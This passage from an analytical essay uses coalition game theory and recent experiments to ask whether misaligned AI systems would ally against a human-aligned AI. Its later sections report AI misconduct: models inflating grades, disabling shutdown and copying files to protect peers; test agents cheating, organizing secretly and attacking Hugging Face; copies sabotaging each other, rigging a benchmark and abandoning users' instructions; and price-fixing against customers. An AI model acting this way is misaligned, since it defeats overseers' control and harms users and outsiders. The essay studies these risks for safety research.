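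With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker systems now prefer each other and drop the strongest. Together they have 7 of the 12 units of power, so they get 3/7 and 4/7 of the prize instead of 1/4 and 1/3. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the smallest winning coalition is the 2 and the 10, which get 1/6 and 5/6 of the prize. The other three removed the 2 when no promises were binding, but now the 10 prefers it because it takes a smaller share than any other partner would.

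The table puts H in different positions in these games.

| Powers | H's power | H's share without binding promises | H's share with binding promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 25% | 43% |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 33% | 57% |
| 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 42% | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2 | 0 | 17% |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4 | 19% | 0 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 33% | 0 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 10 | 48% | 83% |

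Binding mergers help H in four of these positions and hurt it in three. In the running example they help, because Y and H each keep the largest share by partnering with the other, and H's share rises from 20 per cent to 36. This assumes that shares follow power. If the systems can bargain over shares, the bidding can cycle without settling, as it did when the core was empty.

The worst case for H is a merger technology that lets X and Y bind themselves to each other but not to H. Only their pair would then last, and each would get more from it than from the trio. H would be left out even with 40 per cent of the power, provided that X and Y together had the other 60. Yudkowsky expects humans to be in this position because they can't read code. H would be in the same position only if something about it, such as its human overseers, kept X and Y from relying on its commitments.

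A good reputation could help H, but only if H is the stronger partner. Suppose H has 5, the others have 3 and 4, and everyone knows that H never turns on an ally. H and the system with 3 can safely join together, because H won't remove its partner and the partner can't remove H. Both get more than they would in an alliance of all three. If H has 3 instead, a partner with 4 can still remove it, however trustworthy H is.

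### Which partners people choose when a deal counts

Experimenters were testing ideas like Gamson's on groups of three people in the 1950s. In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed that the distribution of strength in a *triad*, a group of three, largely determines which two members will combine. He assumed that each member wants to control the others. If their strengths are 4, 3 and 2, the strongest and the middle player should both want the weakest as an ally, so two pairs are likely. Gamson's theory predicts only the pair of the middle and weakest players, because it has the least combined strength of any winning pair.

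The psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in 1957 with a board game. Three players competed for a prize, and each had a weight that determined how fast they could move. Players could combine at any time and agree on how to divide the prize. The weights varied from game to game, so sometimes one player could beat the other two together and sometimes any two could beat the third. With weights such as 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players tended to ally against the strongest.

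Later experiments didn't always produce the same result. Kline reviewed this work and found evidence for two patterns. In one, the two weak players combined against the strong one and divided the prize roughly according to their weights. In the other, all three pairs formed equally often and the partners split the prize equally. The second pattern fits game theory better, since all three players are equally pivotal when any two can beat the third.

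Kline thought faults in the experiments could have produced these results. If no coalition formed, the player with the largest weight won alone, which gave that player a higher status than the numbers justified. The first two players to agree became the winning coalition, so players hurried into deals without comparing offers. The prize was worth very little, so players may have tried to do what they thought the experimenter wanted. Shelly tried to apply a mathematical model of partner choice to Vinacke and Arkoff's results but couldn't, because they hadn't reported enough information.

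The first of these faults may matter least for AI systems. If X would win a war in which Y and H stayed apart, then X really does have a higher status, and Y and H have good reason to combine. But the triads are not evidence that the weak usually combine against the strong in contests generally.

De Young compared a game in which the larger coalition always won with one in which its size only improved its chances. People were consistently more likely to choose the weaker partner when the larger coalition was certain to win. When chance played a part, they tended to want as much strength on their side as possible. So a weak H that can decide a war may be a more attractive partner if X and Y can predict who will win.

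### An experiment with and without binding deals

The triad experiments let players agree in advance how to divide the prize. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) compared this with having the winners divide it afterwards. They recruited 240 people at Wuhan University in China and put them in groups of four. Three members of each group had 4 votes each, and the fourth had either 7 or 9. Players changed groups and roles between rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

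The strong player needed only one partner to win, while the other three all had to combine to beat it. The same is true when the players have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, since the player with 10 can win with any one of the others.

In the binding version, players voted on a coalition and a division of the prize together. In the delayed version, they formed a coalition first, and its members then voted on the division. Approving a division required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 of the 11 votes in a two-player coalition had slightly too few to decide alone. One with 9 of 13 had enough, and could keep the whole prize.

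With binding deals, players with 7 votes were in the winning coalition 86 per cent of the time, and players with 9 votes about 95 per cent of the time. With delayed deals, players with 7 votes were in it 93 per cent of the time, but players with 9 votes only 49 per cent. In about half of the delayed-deal games with a 9-vote player, the three weak players combined and left the strong one out. The strong player's average share of the prize in delayed-deal games also fell, from 47 per cent with 7 votes to 32 per cent with 9.

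Ke and colleagues then let people send messages while they were choosing partners. This didn't help strong players with 9 votes, who ended up in the winning coalition 40 per cent of the time. In their messages, they asked for an average of 49 per cent of the prize, but once they had a partner, they asked for 70 per cent. More than half of those who had named a split broke their word, so the weak players were right to be suspicious.

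Many strong players still took less than they could have. When a player with 9 votes did form a pair, its partner received 26 per cent of the prize on average, and only 43 per cent of these strong players offered their partner nothing. Human feelings about fairness probably explain some of this restraint. X might not have such feelings, so Y and H would have even less reason to trust X than the weak players had to trust a strong one.

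These results suggest that if H had the 9 votes and couldn't bind itself, the others might also leave it out, whatever its goals, for fear of what it would do later. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen among AI systems. The researchers chose the two-thirds rule so that a few extra votes would make the strong player dominant, and the participants stood to lose only a small amount of money.

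Coalition governments show that a weak member can also gain when promises don't bind. In coalitions with few members, small parties tend to get more than their fair share of ministries. Ke and colleagues suggest this is because a small party can leave at any time and bring down the government, so the large party has to keep offering it enough to stay. H would have similar leverage in an alliance that couldn't win without it. If H merged, it would trade that leverage for whatever the successor guaranteed.

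### Allies who fight over the spoils

In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, the stronger side always wins, so the weaker member of a pair is certain to lose a fight with its partner. If the outcome of wars is uncertain, the weaker member has some chance of winning that second fight too, so a temporary alliance can be worth joining.

The economist Stergios Skaperdas studied this problem in 1998. Two of three rivals can combine against the third, and if they win, they fight each other for the prize. Suppose first that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength. Y and H together beat X 55 per cent of the time. H then beats Y in 20 cases out of 55, so its overall chance is

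0.55 × 20/55 = 0.20

This is what H would have if all three fought separately, and Y gains nothing either. Skaperdas found that such an alliance benefits its members only if their combined force is more effective than the sum of their separate efforts.

For example, suppose each side's chance depends on the square of its strength, so that an army twice as large counts for four times as much. These are the chances of winning the whole prize if the allies fight each other after beating the third system:

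| Alliance | X | Y | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| X and Y against H | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| X and H against Y | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Y and H against X | 40% | 45% | 15% |

Y and H each do best by allying with each other, although each knows that the other will attack it once X is gone. They don't need to read each other's code or trust each other. But H's chance of winning is only 15 per cent, less than the 20 per cent share it would get if all three merged peacefully and divided shares by strength. H would also have to fight two wars, and these figures leave out the damage that either war would do to the planet its humans live on.

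Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang reached similar results in 2010 in a model where members of the winning coalition keep fighting until one is left. With three players, the two weaker ones often combine against the strongest. With four, the three weaker ones may combine against the strongest, or the strongest and the weakest may combine against the middle two. A weak H could therefore ally with the strongest misaligned system against the other two, even though its partner would probably destroy it afterwards.

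So H's weakness alone doesn't reliably predict whether the others will leave it out. A weak H can be too small to matter to a lasting trio, or it can be the partner that will accept the smallest share in a binding merger. Which case applies depends on how strong the others are, which promises bind, and how predictable war is.

A party can also be left out without being weaker than the others. In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, Tremewan (2010) sorted people into two groups by which paintings they preferred, then had them divide money by majority vote in threes, with equal power. When two players came from one group and the third from the other, the third earned significantly less, largely because the other two split the money between themselves more often.

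The players may have favoured their own group, or the shared taste may have made one pair more obvious than the others. The second explanation could apply to AI systems that have no group loyalty. Suppose any two of X, Y and H can win, and each is equally willing to join either of the others. X and Y then need only a conspicuous difference from H to help them settle on each other, such as the fact that H works for humans and they don't.

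## Which partners' goals fit together

X and Y might use a conspicuous difference between H and the others to decide whom to approach first. They would still have to write one set of goals for a single successor to pursue, and some goals are much easier to combine than others.

The standard recipe comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was studying in 1955 how a society should weigh its members' welfare. Applied to a merger, each system gives every possible outcome a utility, and the successor maximizes a weighted sum:

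U = w·u(X) + (1 − w)·u(Y)

Here u(X) and u(Y) are the two systems' utilities, and w is X's weight, a number between 0 and 1.

Harsanyi proved that the successor's goals must take this form if three conditions hold. First, X, Y and the successor must each value a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Second, all three must agree on those probabilities. Third, the successor must be indifferent between two options whenever X and Y both are, and must prefer one whenever they both do. If X and Y disagree about the future, they may both want a different kind of successor, such as one whose weights shift towards whichever of them predicts better.

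The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so X and Y have to bargain over them. They also need a common scale for their utilities, because multiplying all of Y's utilities by ten wouldn't change what Y prefers but would give Y ten times the influence on the sum. One solution is to score each system's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1.

### When a weighted sum gives one side everything

Suppose X and Y have 100 units of resources to divide, and each values every extra unit as much as the last. If w is 0.6 and X gets x units, then

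U = 0.6 × x/100 + 0.4 × (100 − x)/100 = 0.4 + 0.002x

Every unit that moves from Y to X raises U, so the successor spends all 100 on freight. Y gets no proofs despite its weight of 0.4, so it would refuse to sign. At w = 0.5 the successor doesn't care how it divides the units, and at 0.49 it gives them all to Y. This is a severe case of the problem Dai noticed with weighted averages, and it also affects Scott Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs. If both want as many of their objects as possible, and the same materials suit both, maximizing a weighted sum won't reliably produce a 60–40 mix.

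X and Y could instead hold a lottery that gives X a 60 per cent chance of winning, then build a successor that serves only the winner. Before the draw, X expects 60 units and Y expects 40, which is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 60–40 split. They have to write the lottery into their agreement, because a successor already maximizing U wouldn't hold one. Under U, giving X everything is worth 0.6, while the lottery is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

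Or they could agree on the division in advance, with 60 units for freight and 40 for proofs. The successor could still swap resources between the two goals whenever that would advance both.

The problem is less severe if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. If each system's utility grows with the square root of what it gets, the same weights give X about 69 units and Y about 31. If utility grows with the logarithm, X gets 60 and Y gets 40.

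With a fifth of the strength, H would lose such a lottery four times out of five. If people need only a little, H would prefer a small guaranteed share, as Elara-3 did.

### What H would cost its partners

Two parties' goals are *compatible* to the extent that a merged agent can meet one party's goals without sacrificing the other's. If X could use only land to move freight and Y could use only chips to find proofs, each could have everything it wanted without taking anything from the other, even though their goals have nothing in common.

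How compatible H is with X and Y depends on what people want. H might be satisfied with 1 of the 100 units, enough to keep everyone safe and comfortable, leaving 99 for X and Y. Or it might want as much as possible, perhaps to fill the galaxy with happy people, and hold out for as many units as its strength could get it, say 20.

H might also need only 1 unit but forbid things the others want to do. It might insist that nobody anywhere build minds that suffer or run copies of people without their consent. Suppose these rules make the other 99 units 10 per cent less productive. X and Y then lose 9.9 units of output as well as the 1 unit they give H, a total of 10.9. They will include H only if they would lose more by leaving it out.

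| What H wants | Price when there are 100 units | Price when there are 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 1 |
| As much as possible, with the strength to get a fifth | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1 unit, and rules that apply everywhere | 10.9 | 1,000.9 |
| 1 unit, and rules that apply to a tenth of the others' resources | 1.99 | 100.99 |

If the prize is very large, what people need for themselves hardly matters to X and Y, but rules that apply everywhere still reduce their output by a tenth. X and Y still lose less by partnering with an H that has such rules than with one that takes a fifth of everything, as long as the rules reduce productivity by less than about 19 per cent.

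H could demand less of its partners by applying its rules only near people. That might be acceptable for noise or pollution, but it is harder to accept for suffering, which is just as bad far away. A rule also fits poorly into a weighted sum, because the successor would break it whenever the gain in freight and proofs outweighed H's objection. H would therefore want the rule written as a fixed limit on what the successor may do.

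It is hard to say which kind of H people would end up with. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether people's concern for themselves and their families might eventually be satisfied, so that more impartial values take over. He thinks this is a convenient assumption that needs evidence. If it is right, H might first want 1 unit for people's own needs, and then want rules that bind everyone or as many happy lives as possible.

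### What misaligned systems might forbid each other

X wants to move freight. Neither X nor Y cares what the other does with its own land, even if that involves suffering. So if they merge, each gives up only the share that goes to the other. If most misaligned systems are like this, they have an advantage over H as partners, even if H is just as good at reading code and keeping promises.

But some misaligned systems could have broader goals. One that learned from human writing might pick up a distorted version of a human moral rule and want everyone to follow it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 AI models chose between pairs of questions and then answered the ones they chose. The models avoided obscene questions even more strongly than questions whose answers might cause harm. This is weak evidence that a model would want to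 forbid obscenity, because one that avoids it may not mind if others produce it.

Misaligned systems with similar values could also be bad partners for each other. Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering. The two groups may think alike, but with unlimited power, one would fill the universe with bliss and the other would empty it. Egoists are also alike in that each wants the best for himself, which is why they compete.

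Carlsmith uses Scott Alexander's comparison to explain how values that usually agree can diverge. Several San Francisco Bay Area train lines follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in opposite directions. Two AIs could likewise agree on every question anyone had asked them and still want very different things once they could rearrange a galaxy. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but it is a reason to be cautious about tests that use ordinary questions.

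### Whether present AI systems share values

Much of the recent debate about AI values responds to Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between two at a time, presenting each pair in both orders. They then calculated the utilities that best predicted each model's choices.

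Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text, but they didn't test that explanation. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. When the outcomes were quantities, such as lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' choices well. If future systems valued resources this way, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would divide the resources between them instead of giving one side everything.

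Other results bear more directly on which AIs might merge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which could make them reluctant to merge by rewriting themselves.

Critics doubt that these choices reveal stable preferences. GPT-4o had seemed to value people of some nationalities above others, but *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that it chose a neutral option every time researchers offered one. The paper also cites a study in which models that preferred one option to another often failed to prefer an improved version of the first.

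A model's measured preferences also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make similar choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes held up, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) varied the format of questions about outcomes such as shutdown and loss of memory. Almost 88 per cent of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. This was a short project, and only five of its eight models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. But if the result is right, two models that look alike in one test could look quite different in another.

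A more serious problem for predictions about mergers is that models may not act on the preferences they report. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that if their essay, translation or other work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly 51.2 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time. Stated preferences therefore don't show that AI systems care about their goals enough to give up their independence for them, as a merger would require.

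Models' choices may be a better guide to their goals than their statements. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models had to start on the tasks they picked. They ranked question types similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models (1 would mean identical rankings). For tasks from real occupations, the typical correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had almost nothing in common. When given free time to write, most models wrote contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and silence. Their choices varied more when they could spend the time using a web browser and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical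 patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. So models that sound alike may differ more when they can act, and how they act matters more for a merger.

### Closer to each other, or closer to humans?

Models could resemble each other because they have all learned human values, in which case they would also resemble H. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each possible answer reflected one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The models' overall priorities were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. The average model's priorities also had a 0.99 correlation with the average human's. Individual people differed much more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread may be noise, since each person answered only about 110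 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000.

This seems to conflict with *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents and found that the models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most models were further from the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. The results may be compatible, because a correlation compares only the order of someone's priorities, not their strength. Huang and colleagues also found that models rated values more highly overall than people did. Models may rank values in roughly the order an average person would, but hold them unusually strongly and uniformly.

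Models can differ even when they are trained on much of the same text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama models leaned towards "agency", and those built on Google's Gemma models towards "communion", two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe values. The difference remained even when the later training was identical.

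Nearly all this evidence comes from models that companies have trained to be helpful to people. That training has failed in X and Y, so it is uncertain how much of the resemblance they would keep.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, deliberately made three such models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contributed most to the misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every model. When they restored the original versions of the top five in the finance model, misaligned answers fell from 51 per cent to 12.5 per cent. But all three models began as copies of the same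 small model, so this is weak evidence about misaligned systems from different companies.

Misaligned models of this kind may not have stable goals to compare. Graham and colleagues asked several of them the same questions 20 times each. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's life, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?" Ordinary models from leading companies rarely contradicted themselves on these questions. In a few trials with politically slanted models, adding harmless examples to the training data restored consistency, so the crude training method may have caused the inconsistency. X and Y, which can plan for years, would presumably be much more consistent.

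Some simple geometry shows what shared training data could do. Picture values as points on a map, with H at the point that represents human values. Human writing pulls X and Y towards that point, but each misses it by a distance r. If they miss in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other, the distance between them is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r. The shared data has then brought X and Y closer to each other and closer still to H. In general, if ρ is the correlation between their errors, the distance between X and Y is

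r × √(2(1 − ρ))

X and Y are closer to each other than to H only if ρ is above 0.5. Shared data therefore makes them better partners for each other than for H only if it gives them mostly the same faults.

The evidence on that is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' models departed from human values in broadly similar ways. Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' models preferred questions that invited abstract reflection to the practical ones people actually ask, although no company seems to have trained them to. But Christian and colleagues found differences between models, and models also vary in what they do with tools. Shared data most likely brings present models closer both to each other and to humans, at least on familiar questions. It is much less clear that two misaligned systems from different companies would share enough faults to be closer to each other than to H.

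If Y did keep some human values, X and Y would give up less in total by including H. Suppose Y already avoids everything H forbids. If X and Y divide the other 99 units according to their strength, H's rules affect only the 56 or so that go to X, so the total they give up falls from 10.9 units to about 6.6. X bears all the lost productivity, so Y has less reason to leave H out.

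## How present AI systems behave when they can band together

Even if X and Y had similar goals, they might not choose each other as partners. Researchers can't observe systems as capable as X and Y making that choice, but they have put current language models into groups, given them votes or simulated armies, and recorded which ones end up on the losing side.

### Who gets left out

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a single language model play three representatives, each told to get as many points as possible for its own group. One representative put a plan to the vote, and if it failed, every group received a fallback amount.

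Ali ran 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions under each voting rule, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in all three roles. Every game included a plan that would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. When two votes were enough, the representatives passed 15 of 24 offers, and one group lost points in each of the 15. When all three had to agree, they passed only two offers, and both helped every group. A veto would protect H in the same way, but in the other 22 cases the need for unanimity left all three groups with the fallback.

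Ali then gave the roles to Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and required all three votes. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second group's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| An alternative that nobody put forward | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group's representative voted against the offer, so the proposer's group got 41 points when it could have had 51 or 57. In all 60 games, the representative that stood to lose asked for a plan that would help everyone, but only six games ended with such a plan. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, which is about what picking plans at random would have achieved.

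These failures look more like poor calculation than hostility to the third party, and more capable models may avoid them. But if two votes were enough, better calculation wouldn't protect H, because the others would gain by leaving it out. The games can't show whether models prefer some partners to others, since the same model played every role.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) has different AI models compete in a game modelled on the television programme *Survivor*. Seven players with anonymous names talk privately in pairs, make speeches and vote out one player in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent or so expected if all seven players were equally good.

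So the other models didn't reliably combine against the strongest player, whereas the systems with powers of 3, 4 and 5 do combine against the one with 10. But GPT-5.5 was strong only in persuasion. It had one vote, like every other player, and couldn't use force against its allies after the game. Murphy's ranking also counts only wins, so it doesn't show whether the weakest models were eliminated first.

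*SocialGym* (2026) reports on similar games in which players vote each other out. After one player calls for another's removal, 65 per cent of the other players' votes go to the player named, compared with 24 per cent by chance. When GPT-5-mini, the most persuasive model, first called for a player's removal, that player was voted out 69 per cent of the time. Players may therefore sometimes be removed mainly because another player named them first.

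In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers negotiate and then move their armies, so everyone can see who is becoming dangerous. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) put each model in charge of France for 20 games against the same opponents. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 scored highest. o3 typically built a large army and stayed on good terms with the other powers, who viewed Kimi-K2 much less favorably. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. The lead may have shrunk because o3's agreements held it back.

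A strong player therefore doesn't necessarily become the target, at least in a game between language models. But rating a player as friendly is not the same as allying with it, and every player in Diplomacy wants the same territory. None of these games has two players with compatible goals and a third whose goals conflict with theirs.

### Whether AIs favour other AIs

X and Y might choose each other just because H works for humans and they don't. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a visible difference of this kind is enough to divide a group. The experiment put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, into two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader. In the other, they repeatedly voted members out until the group was the size of its smallest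 family. No agent gained anything by staying in the group or by helping its own family.

Del Giudice and colleagues then looked for clusters of agents that tended to vote alike. They scored each game from about 0, when the clusters were unrelated to family, to 1, when the two matched exactly. Scores in the vote-out game stayed below 0.1 when the agents couldn't see each other's family, and ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 when they could. The clusters followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them so that each agent had a false one. They also followed colour labels such as teal and coral, with scores of up to 0.95. In the leader election, the clusters were weaker but followed the same pattern.

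This supports the idea that X and Y could combine against H over a superficial difference, but whether they would depends on which difference they notice. X and Y match if the labels are "works for humans" and "doesn't", but no two systems match if each is labeled with the name of a different maker. Hiding the labels removed the clusters in these games, but H may have to reveal that it works for humans to negotiate on their behalf.

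In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group, even though membership meant nothing. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether they were really dealing with humans.

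The result is encouraging for people but harder to apply to H, an AI that acts for people. X and Y might treat H as they treat humans, or as an AI from another group. The experiment had no group of AIs acting for people, so it doesn't show which is more likely. Also, the agents' restraint towards humans probably comes from training that has failed in X and Y.

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between pairs of descriptions, one written by a human and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the AI-written descriptions of consumer products and scientific papers. Laurito and colleagues warn that AIs making economic decisions could discriminate against people in this way.

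*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable preference among models for their own writing over other models' writing. The models seem to favour AI-written text in general, which would help H as much as X or Y, since H can write like an AI too. Humans who write their own proposals would be at a disadvantage.

Murphy found some favouritism between models from the same company. In games where the two finalists came from different companies, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to support the finalist from its own company. The effect was 15.7 points for finalists from OpenAI and 3.7 points for those from Anthropic, though the Anthropic figure could be due to chance. The players had anonymous names, so the voters may have been responding to a familiar way of arguing. If X, Y and H all come from different companies, this favouritism gives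 X no reason to prefer Y to H.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) report behaviour that looks more like loyalty. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, office tasks that could lead to another AI's shutdown. In one task, a model had to grade another agent whose work deserved a failing mark, and under company rules any agent that failed would be shut down. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being asked, by inflating its marks, disabling the shutdown or copying its files to safety. They did this more often for agents that had cooperated with them before, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

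The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". To tell these apart, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, tested four models with a human employee in the other agent's place. The employee would lose their job if they got the same bad marks. The models protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

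This counts against solidarity, although about 50 runs per condition could be too few to detect a moderate difference. The rates are also not very stable. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, and when Potter's team ran that model again, it didn't reproduce its own published figures either.

In the original experiments, the agent at risk came from the same model family as the grader. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, includes tests with agents from other families. In other tests, the model has to choose between an AI and a human partner it trusts. These tests are closer to the choice X would face between Y and H. But X and Y also compete for resources, while an office assistant that saves another agent doesn't give up anything it wanted for itself.

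### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI agents banded together without being asked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, in a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents with those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. One set up an unauthorized message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

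Two staff members from the research organization METR and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

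The group organized itself quickly. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents who received these assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work from the coordinator, directly or indirectly. Agents also developed shared signals for claiming a job or stopping one.

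Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. This apparent sacrifice may have been small, since some of the volunteers were among the many agents who believed they had already seen something that would disqualify them.

METR's account is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators also studied only agents that had used the message board, so the report can't show how those agents differed from the many thousands that hadn't.

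The incident is good evidence that AIs can form a large group faster than their developer notices, but much weaker evidence about X and Y. These agents all came from one developer and had similar training. Those with impossible tasks also had the same goal, and a trick that fooled the scorer would help all of them. One agent's pass didn't leave another worse off, whereas X and Y would have to divide whatever they won.

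The incident is less reassuring about human-aligned systems. Conspirators have reason to fear such a system because it might warn people. A LessWrong discussion of METR's report quotes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

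### Copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of agents from one developer with different goals. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one piece of software and told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers gave them four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

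Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In other runs, all three agents agreed to a truce, often apologising and asking a human to decide. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

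Sharing a developer, and even a model, didn't make these agents allies when their tasks conflicted. This fits the view that two misaligned systems have no built-in reason to side with each other. But some agents that started out fighting later agreed to a truce, and the more recent models did so far more often. Anthropic classified the runs by how they ended, so the results don't show whether two agents ever combined against the third.

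In several runs with Mythos 5, the settlement came close to a merger. The agents agreed to test which programming language gave the fastest program and to let the winner have the software. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two accepted the result and dropped the instructions their users had given them. An AI that keeps its word to other AIs may do so at the expense of the people it works for, which is a reason for caution about relying on H.

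Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product. Each was supposed to maximize its own profit. When they could talk privately, they began fixing prices almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Like X and Y, the sellers were rivals, and they still reached a deal at the expense of outsiders, in this case their customers. However, no agent represented the customers, so none of the sellers had to choose between a rival and a party in H's position.

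Another result counts against the argument that AIs will cooperate because they reason alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does better if nobody betrays anyone. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which reduced their total reward. They were as predictable to each other as Ruthenis expects superintelligences to be, but this didn't help them cooperate. A sharper test would be to tell some agents that they faced a copy and others that they faced a stranger, then compare how often each group cooperated.

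### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which AI systems with conflicting goals can merge and one of them acts on humanity's behalf. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies a related question, using game theory to analyze how language-model agents form teams. But those agents team up for a task and can join different teams for the next one, which systems that had merged could not do.

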